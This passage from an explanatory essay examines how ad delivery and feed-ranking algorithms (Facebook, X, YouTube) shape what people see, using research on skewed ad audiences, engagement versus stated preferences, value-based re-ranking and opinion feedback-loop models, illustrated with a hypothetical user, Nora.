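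The auction formula explains only part of this. When a campaign pays for reach, the desired action is just seeing the ad, so the estimated action rate should be about the same for both sides. But Facebook told advertisers in its guidance at the time that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions", so predicted relevance probably affected the price in some other way, perhaps through the quality score, although outsiders cannot check this.

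Another experiment shows that Facebook judged an ad's politics before users reacted to it. Ali and colleagues ran three ads that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to an official voting page, but Facebook's crawler was sent to Trump's website for one ad, Sanders's for another and neutral information for the third. The audiences still split along party lines. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost up to 1.5 times as much when the crawler had been sent to Sanders's website.

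This is stronger evidence of narrowing than a one-sided feed would be, because the audience had not chosen whom to follow and the advertisers had asked for both sides. But it comes from a small number of ads from an unknown advertiser, and the researchers did not measure anyone's opinions.

In 2019 Google said it would limit the targeting of election ads so that more people would see them. Ali and colleagues point out that such limits can increase the platform's influence over who sees the ads, because a broader target gives the delivery system more people to choose from.

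### What Meta changed

When the US government sued over housing ads in 2019, Facebook replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. But in a 2023 paper, Meta acknowledged the outside research. It argued that some differences in delivery may reflect real differences in interest, while accepting that those interests may reflect past injustice.

By then Meta had restricted targeting. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the US can no longer select people by age, gender or ZIP code, and Meta has removed options related to political affiliation for all ads. A lawsuit also forced Meta to change how it delivers ads. Under a settlement that a court approved in June 2022, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what the Justice Department calls the Variance Reduction System.

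Meta's system compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who were eligible to see it, then raises or lowers bids to bring the two audiences closer together. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. For each group, the system takes the absolute difference between its share of the eligible audience and its share of impressions. The variance is half the sum of these differences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta launched the system for American housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to job and credit ads by that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

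Imana and colleagues tested the system in 36 paired experiments. They labelled ads for other products as housing ads, which switches the system on, and ran unlabelled copies for comparison. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six closer comparisons, both demographic groups saw less of the ad than they did without the system.

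The voluntary extension to job and credit ads seemed much weaker. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's measure because it counts impressions instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal.

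The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing job ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination in job ads, a ruling Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

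None of this corrects for political views. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that advertisers can opt in to the Variance Reduction System by labelling their campaigns as a special category, but the system adjusts only for age, gender and race. The paper also discusses reserving part of a budget for each group. A campaign could reserve money to reach its opponents, but the Sanders ad already had a separate budget for conservatives and still reached fewer of them than the Trump ad did.

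### Automated campaigns

Advertisers now hand much of the targeting stage to the platforms as well. With Meta's Advantage+ audience, they can set firm limits such as location and a minimum age, but the system treats their other preferences as suggestions. With Google's Performance Max, advertisers supply text, images and optional hints about their audience, and Google decides who sees the ads and where they appear across Search, YouTube, Gmail and its other services. The developer page *Ads and Commerce* lists Advantage+ audience and lookalikes among the features Meta removes from housing, employment and financial ads.

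Both companies also offer tools that generate text and images for ads. In the 2019 experiments, the image had the largest effect on who saw an ad, so using a generated image may also change the audience. If the system makes several versions and favours whichever gets the most clicks, the message and its audience can change together without anyone at the campaign deciding on either.

Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of data. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and ads from 16 December, though not initially in the EU, the UK or South Korea. A chat about hiking, for example, could lead to ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about politics, religion or health to show ads. If Nora asked the assistant where to park in the city centre, her question would be about parking rather than politics,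 but it might still help to predict how she would respond to an ad about the ban.

### The EU's rules on political ads

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising covers ad delivery as well as targeting. Since 10 October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver political ads online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent for that specific use. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. Political ads must also carry a label and identify who paid for them.

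Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules applied. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered ads about social issues. Both companies cited legal uncertainty and called the requirements unworkable.

If Nora's city is in the EU, neither campaign can still buy the Facebook ads in the example above. They can publish ordinary posts about the ban, but the recommender system determines who sees those posts beyond each campaign's own followers. If it doesn't show a campaign's posts to Nora, the campaign can't pay Facebook to show them to her.

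## Does engagement show what people value?

X's ranking score and Meta's ad auction both favour whatever a person seems likely to act on. This serves the person only if their actions show what they want. Economists call the wants they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences" and the wants people report when asked "stated preferences". They have usually trusted revealed preferences more. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, give two reasons: people's answers may not predict their behaviour, and people may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear.

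Engagement is often a good guide to what people value. The calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in a poster for their paper *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They also give an example where this reasoning fails. A party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips without much thought, so the host, meaning well, refills it. The guest finishes that too and goes home wishing they had eaten less. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been the right choice.

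### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues build a mathematical model of the party example. They assume the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

The model splits each user into an impulsive side and a considered side. Suppose Nora is watching short videos. With probability p, a video appeals to her impulsive side and she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. Her considered side gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span". On average, a visit then has this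 length and this net benefit:

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos Nora wanted to watch and the second covers those she watched after she'd had enough. She doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the videos more moreish has these effects:

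| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of videos watched would count every increase in moreishness up to 0.9 as an improvement, and would have no explanation when Nora suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

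Longer visits can also mean that Nora benefits more. If p is 0 and q is 8/9, she again watches nine videos on average, but her benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell the two cases apart by the length of her visits.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even if nobody acts on impulse. For example, people may watch a long series of instructional videos when they could have learned what they needed from one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish than the most beneficial content, or longer in span and lower in value. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

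A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people how satisfied they are after a visit. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the paper suggests using them to decide how much to trust engagement rather than to rank posts directly.

The model shows how engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the preferences of Nora's considered side are her real ones. That is a debatable philosophical claim, since someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may still have been right to enjoy it.

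*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) experimentally compared recommendations that matched what people actually wanted with ones that matched what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed the content more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that measured only clicks would have correctly predicted enjoyment but missed these other effects.

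### Users' values and X's feed

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is about how much people watch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (PNAS, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues investigated whether a feed that learns from engagement favours the things people say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "Following" feed, which shows accounts they had chosen to follow, and from their ranked "For You" feed.

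The researchers measured values with a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which places 19 basic values around a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. The values form four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, equality, protecting nature |
| Conservation | Tradition, security, obeying rules |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth |
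| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure |

Epstein and colleagues used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. They then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. Their measure of amplification therefore leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

The study compared these results with people's own priorities using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose Nora ranks four values in the order caring, independent thought, tradition, wealth, and the feed amplifies them in the order tradition, independent thought, wealth, caring. The differences in rank are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so their squares sum to 14. For four items, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (4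 × 15) = −0.4.

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. Amplification correlated negatively with people's values, at −0.15. The ranking favoured conservation most strongly and openness to change slightly, and demoted self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans:

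| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Amplification by the For You feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |

These correlations are modest. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that X's ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats.

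The amplification figures also seem to describe one pattern across all users, rather than a separate one for each person. If so, some of the party gap may exist because a ranking that favours tradition and obeying rules suits Republicans better, even if X's system has learned nothing different about the two groups.

Participants underestimated the mismatch. Their impressions of what the feed amplified correlated slightly positively with their values, at 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans.

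### The reply explanation

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead a system that learns from people's behaviour to amplify posts that don't suit them, even if they follow accounts and like and repost posts that do. People sometimes reply in order to object, and X's 2023 code weighted replies 27 times as heavily as likes. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts of that type, argue with those too, and cause the system to send still more.

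This is a proposed explanation. The researchers did not test it by experiment, and they say future work must do so. They also have little data on replies. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the research, reports that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. The paper does not show this. Likes and reposts, which were in line with users' values, made up more than 90% of recorded engagement. The explanation depends on a rare action having a large weight.

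Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of the explanation in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger. Bier added that X had recently given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost may be the weight's increase from 5 to 20 in the August code, though that adds 15 rather than multiplying by 15. Either way, the 2024 data come from an older system than the one X runs now.

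Bier's account doesn't explain the gap between the parties. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The paper gives some support to the first possibility, because the posts with the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Republicans who reply to whatever they see would then find less to object to.

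### What people said they wanted to see

A feed can serve someone well even when it shows posts that conflict with their values. A voter who ranks tolerance first may still want to see an intolerant post by a local councillor before deciding how to vote. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about individual tweets.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also judged its leaning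 and its hostility towards the other side, and said how it made them feel about each side.

Each person's two feeds were collected at the same moment, so differences between people could not explain the results. The chronological feed also reflected whom each person had chosen to follow. Asking people whether they wanted to see a tweet revealed preferences that their follows could not. For example, someone may follow a friend for family news but not want to read the friend's political arguments.

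According to an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Tweets from the ranked feed also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. These were immediate reactions, so they do not establish a lasting change in attitudes.

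People reported feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less of the other three, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

Across all tweets, people said they slightly preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so engagement, measured as time spent, was consistent with people's stated preferences for the feed as a whole but not for political tweets.

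The sample is one reason for caution, since about 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, both higher shares than among Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets is also tiring, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. They also had GPT-4 label the same tweets to check participants' judgements, and the results were similar.

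### The cost of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed did not differ significantly from the engagement ranking in how it made people feel about the two sides.

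In the earlier version of the paper, 48% of political tweets in the chronological feed came from the reader's own side and 11% from the other, compared with 50% and 16% in the ranked feed. Engagement ranking showed people more political tweets from the other side, perhaps partly because angry posts attract replies, but people asked for less of this when they had the choice.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but favour their own party after reflection as well. If so, relying on users' considered judgement will do little to broaden their political reading.

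The one-sidedness may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so a reader who would have welcomed civil posts from the other side may have had few to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that were less hostile to the other side, rather than at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. With only three possible scores, ties must have been common, which would give the tie-breaking rule a lot of influence. The researchers chose that rule, so part of the improvement came from them rather than from the users.

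### Ranking a feed by stated values

Platforms already ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can help retain users. Engagement still dominates, however, because people answer surveys far less often than they click. Asking people about their values could reduce this problem, since a system could apply one set of answers to every post.

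Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which shares several authors with the PNAS study. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If Nora sets caring to 1 and tradition to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for tradition gets 4 − 1 = 3. X's ranking score is also a weighted sum, but it uses predicted actions instead of values that Nora chose.

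GPT-4o's labels were slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than a typical individual rater's were. In two experiments in 2025, the researchers then tested whether people could tell a value-ranked version of their own X feed from the original. In the first, 141 people completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and each person's value-ranked feed promoted one value they held strongly. Participants picked the right feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The success rate was 73% among those who changed one slider and about 62% among those who changed more.

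The researchers also examined 188 re-ranked feeds, four from each of the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders. They compared the order of posts in each feed with the engagement ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean was 0.06, so on average the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs and disagreed on 47%.

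Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a tau of about 0. The correlation shows that ranking by values changes a feed a great deal, but not that the change makes people better off. The experiments tested whether people recognised their value-ranked feeds, not whether they would choose to keep using them. The system could also reorder only posts that X had already selected for the For You feed.

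People's slider settings had a mean correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. Some participants may have struggled with 19 sliders, and a few complained that there were too many. But some may have wanted a feed that did not simply match their values. If so, a mismatch between a person's values and their feed is not always a fault, which also matters for interpreting the PNAS study.

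How a platform asks can also change what people say they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people who describe their ideal feed often fail to foresee gaps and awkward cases. They developed an interview that guides people through these problems, and used the answers to build custom feeds on Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred those feeds to ones built from their own unaided descriptions. A hasty questionnaire could therefore misrepresent people almost as badly as their clicks do.

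### Re-ranking with language models

A language model can also rank items directly from written instructions. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this with YouTube recommendations, using 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 American adults. For each session, three language models received summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of the videos YouTube had recommended next, and reordered the recommendations.

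The first set of instructions asked the language models only for a good match with the person's history. The main results come from right-leaning sessions, because the data contained fewer left-leaning ones. In YouTube's own ranking, a video that shared the session's political leaning had a 50% chance of appearing above one that did not. The language models raised this to between 59% and 71% without being told to consider politics. They also matched the history's topics better. Two of the three models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, but the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not do so significantly.

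The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and political views and to demote conspiratorial and extreme content. With these instructions, a conspiratorial or extreme video had a 24% to 43% chance of appearing above another video, compared with 48% in YouTube's order. The models' rankings lost most of their gain in relevance but remained at least as relevant as YouTube's. The variety of political views near the top recovered only to roughly YouTube's level.

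No users saw these rankings, so the study did not test whether people would have liked them. When the researchers compared the labels with human judgements, 38% of the videos that the labelling model had flagged as conspiratorial or extreme were false alarms. The instructions also expressed the researchers' values, not the viewers'. Nora would have no more say over such a feed than over X's weights, unless the platform let her write the instructions.

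### Would such feeds only echo the user?

If Nora can choose the values in her feed, she may choose to see only people like herself. There is some evidence for this objection. Milli and colleagues' third feed, which ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, showed them fewer tweets from the other political side.

When 404 Media raised the danger of a feed in which everything matches the user's values, Epstein agreed and called it "a very scary and dark reality". But Epstein argued that choosing values in advance makes people think about what they care about, unlike reacting to whatever appears. Epstein speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content and engaging with the other side, but acknowledged that there was no data to back this up.

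People with opposing opinions can share values, which helps Epstein's case. Nora opposes the car ban and Tom supports it, but both may care about the people who live in the city centre, so a feed that promotes caring could include posts from each side. But Schwartz's list is not much help to someone who wants to see disagreement. Even the tolerance slider promotes posts that express tolerance, which can all come from one side.

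Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two safeguards. A platform could limit how far any user can raise or lower a value, relative to the rest of the population, so that nobody could suppress a competing value completely. It could also use "bridging" algorithms, which find posts that go against a user's values but still win broad approval. They tested neither safeguard, and both would override some of what users had asked for.

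## Can repeated recommendation strengthen the views it starts from?

A feed that echoes Nora's opinion of the car ban need not strengthen it. In the simplest mathematical model of opinion change, a perfect echo has no effect at all. Let θ be her opinion, where 0 is neutral and 1 is complete opposition to the ban, and let x be the position of the item the system recommends. Each item moves her a fraction α of the way towards it:

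θ(t+1) = (1 − α)θ(t) + αx(t)

If x equals θ, the right-hand side is just θ. Nora could watch a thousand such videos and end up where she began.

Nora's opinion keeps drifting only if the items stay more extreme than she is. Suppose α is 0.1, she starts at 0.2, and each item sits 0.2 further out than her current opinion. She then moves 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per item and reaches 1.0 after 40 items. If every item sat at 0.4 instead, her opinion would approach 0.4 and go no further.

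| What the system shows | Nora's opinion after 40 items |
|---|---|
| Items that match her opinion | 0.20 |
| Items fixed at 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Items always 0.2 beyond her opinion | 1.00 |
| The same, but with no items beyond 1 | 0.93 |
| Items always 0.2 beyond her, plus a 5% pull back to her first opinion | 0.53 |

To reach exactly 1.0, Nora needs items that go beyond complete opposition, the last of them at 1.18. If the scale ends at 1, she slows down once she passes 0.8. The last row adds the assumption that people stay partly attached to the opinion they started with, which Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) take from an older model of social influence in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*. With a pull of only 5% per item toward her starting opinion, Nora never gets past 0.58. The prediction depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which a platform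 can't determine from click records.

### Where the push comes from

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses the same updating rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's recommender shows an item at 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else. If α is again 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 are at 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items.

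The system in this example is designed only to match each neighbour's opinion. The neighbours' opinions move apart because the system rounds each one to the nearest extreme. If it had items at 0.51 and 0.49 to show them, neither opinion would change. Whether a real platform behaves like this depends on how many moderate posts it has and whether its ranking favours them.

De Pasquale and colleagues suggest replacing some recommendations with random ones, but views can still end up far apart. If a fifth of the items are random, the average item for someone above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the two neighbours would settle at around 0.9 and 0.1.

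In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, more randomness reduced both polarization and engagement. Engagement fell because the model assumes that people engage only with what they agree with. The researchers acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends them, as X users do when they reply to object, so showing Nora more posts in favour of the ban might not reduce her engagement. The engagement formula also fits the opinion scale poorly, because it multiplies the user's opinion by the item's position. Someone at 0.2 therefore engages more with an item at 1 than with one at 0, even though 0 is closer to their opinion.

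Even recommendations that closely match people's views could matter if they change whom people follow. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. Users were influenced only by posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and sometimes unfollowed someone they disagreed with and followed the author of a recommended post they agreed with. When the system recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, the network split into like-minded groups before opinions had moved far apart. Polarization came later than when the system recommended people with shared contacts, but it was eventually stronger.

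This fits the simple model. A closely matched post barely moves the reader, but it introduces a like-minded person to follow. The recommender first helps to build an echo chamber, which then affects opinion. The result relies on the assumption that distant views have no influence, so a user at 0 in this simulation could read posts at 0.5 forever without moving.

### Interests that grow with exposure

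*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in a type of item rather than their position on an issue. Interest can take any value, and the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e<sup>−interest</sup>). Each type of item has its own step size. If the step is 0.01, a click raises the user's interest by 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

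Suppose Nora's interest in videos about the ban is 0. She clicks half the time, so on average her interest doesn't change. At an interest of 1 she clicks 73% of the time, which raises her interest by an average of 0.0046 per video. At 3 she clicks 95% of the time, and the average rise is 0.0091. A few chance clicks at the beginning could therefore make her interest grow faster and faster. Below 0, her interest falls in the same way, and she comes to avoid the topic.

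Jiang and colleagues call unlimited movement of this kind "degeneracy". They tested five recommenders, each picking five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 steps. With four of them, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still became more extreme, though much more slowly.

A system that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster degeneracy than systems that had to learn them. Adding a little random error to its knowledge sped up degeneracy further, because the system more quickly found items in which the user's interest could grow. Larger errors slowed degeneracy down. The best remedy was to keep adding new items. When the pool kept growing, a system that always tried unseen items first almost stopped degeneracy.

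The crucial assumption is that exposure increases interest. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies interest by (1 + k). If k is positive, interest grows without limit, and if k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level. If Nora gets tired of videos about the ban, k is negative and the loop corrects itself. Jiang and colleagues accept that whether this growth happens depends on the user, and that the recommender can only slow it down or speed it up. Interest is also different from belief, so Nora could become obsessed with the car ban and still oppose it only mildly.

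### When only the estimate changes

A system can also become more certain about a person who has not changed. Suppose the app estimates that Nora will finish 60% of videos against the ban and 50% of cycling videos. The first estimate is right, but she would finish 70% of the cycling videos. If the app always shows the type with the higher estimate, it never shows her a cycling video. After 500 videos, it has strong evidence for its first estimate, but its estimate for cycling videos is still 50%.

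Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a milder version of this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 users have fixed preferences, but the system can still change what they choose, because people tend to pick items near the top of a list. In the simulation, an item's appeal is the user's preference multiplied by rank<sup>−0.8</sup>. If Nora's preference is 0.6 for the first item and 0.9 for the second, their appeal is 0.60 and 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.52. She picks the first item even though she prefers the second, and the system records her choice as evidence that she likes the first.

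Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the user most similar to them. When the system trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. When it retrained after every round, the overlap rose above that level and kept rising, with no matching gain in benefit to users. Users whose choices had become most like those of their closest match tended to lose the most benefit.

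This loop made people's behaviour more alike, whereas the opinion models push people apart. A recommender that has mostly learned from the majority could pull Nora towards what other people watch, even if her own taste is unusual. The platform may also not notice. Chaney and colleagues point out that when a company tests a new system on records of what users chose under the old one, the test favours systems that resemble the old one.

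### The diversity paradox

Some researchers have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied while making different people's consumption more similar. This "diversity paradox" could occur if, for example, a bookshop persuaded every customer to try the same bestseller, which was new to each of them.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that the first half of the paradox is misleading. They started with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight recommenders that retrained every month. They also varied the adoption rate, which is how often users picked from the recommendations instead of choosing for themselves.

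At the end of the two years, users who had relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group over time, each person's consumption became less varied at every adoption rate. With three of the recommenders, full adoption more than doubled the similarity between Amazon customers compared with no adoption, while the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%.

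Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the falling variety to the feedback loop. However, they also tested an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. The simulated users' own habits may explain much of the fall, because when they choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often bought or played before, and another 40% are generally popular. The study concerns shopping and music, so it provides no direct evidence about opinions.

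### A popularity loop with real readers

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on measured behaviour. The researchers asked 432 Americans to choose one of ten news articles about the same event, listed in random order and labelled by political leaning, and then to say whether they would like or share it.

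Participants were about 9% more likely to click an article than the one directly below it, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the tenth. They also somewhat preferred articles that matched their views. Those with extreme views picked articles from the category that exactly matched their own views about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. About half of their clicks led to a like or share, compared with 30–40% for other participants.

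That last difference matters when a ranking rewards likes and shares. Suppose a click is worth one point and a like or share adds 100. An article earns 5,100 points if readers with extreme views click it 100 times and half of those clicks lead to a like or share. It earns 3,600 points from 100 clicks by moderate readers, 35% of which lead to a like or share. The article that readers with extreme views prefer then moves up the list, where moderate readers are more likely to click it.

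D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this with another 1,534 participants, whose choices updated the lists that later participants saw. In the neutral version, only clicks counted and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other version, a like or share added 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each saw a ranking based only on their own group's choices.

| Average position in the list | Neutral ranking | Personalised ranking for right-leaning readers |
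|---|---|---|
| Centrist articles | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Extreme-right articles | 7.7 | 3.2 |

With the personalised ranking, both left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. Centrist readers showed no significant change.

This is the best evidence here that a loop can make people's reading more extreme, because real people made the choices. But no participant saw a long series of recommendations. Each chose one article per topic, so their choices affected what later readers were shown, not what they were shown themselves. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, not changes in opinion. Their simulations suggest that personalisation had a larger effect on polarisation than the reward for likes, but the experiment can't confirm this because it changed both together.

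### What producers learn

Repeated ranking could also change which posts are available to recommend. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking systems reward some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes as a result. If angry posts about the car ban get the most views, the local campaigners who write them will probably write more. Nora's feed could then become angrier even if the system's estimate of her, its ranking weights and her own opinion stayed the same.

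An experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds would not detect this effect, because both groups read posts by people who have learned to write for the ranked feed. Clementson uses this argument to explain how mixed findings on short-term persuasion could coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information.

Ranking can also reduce the supply of creators. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. A popular creator suits both large groups, while a niche creator suits the small one. If the system shows every user their favourite, the niche creator gets 10 of 210 views, or about 5%. Creators in the model usually quit if they get less than 10%, so this one almost certainly leaves. The small group's best remaining option then has a value of 0.2, down from 0.9.

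Schüepp and colleagues model creators who stay but move towards the opinions of the people who watch them. They find that a recommender that maximises user satisfaction makes creators form clusters of opinion. A system that also takes account of each user's social contacts produces fewer clusters but less satisfaction. Both results depend on defining satisfaction as closeness between the user's opinion and the creator's. If some users enjoyed hearing opposing views, maximising their satisfaction could mean continuing to show them creators with different opinions.

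Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further, arguing that the audience's effect on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. This conclusion also comes from a model. To test it, researchers would need to track the same people's posts before and after a ranking change, and separate what those people learned from changes in who was posting.

### The incentive to change users

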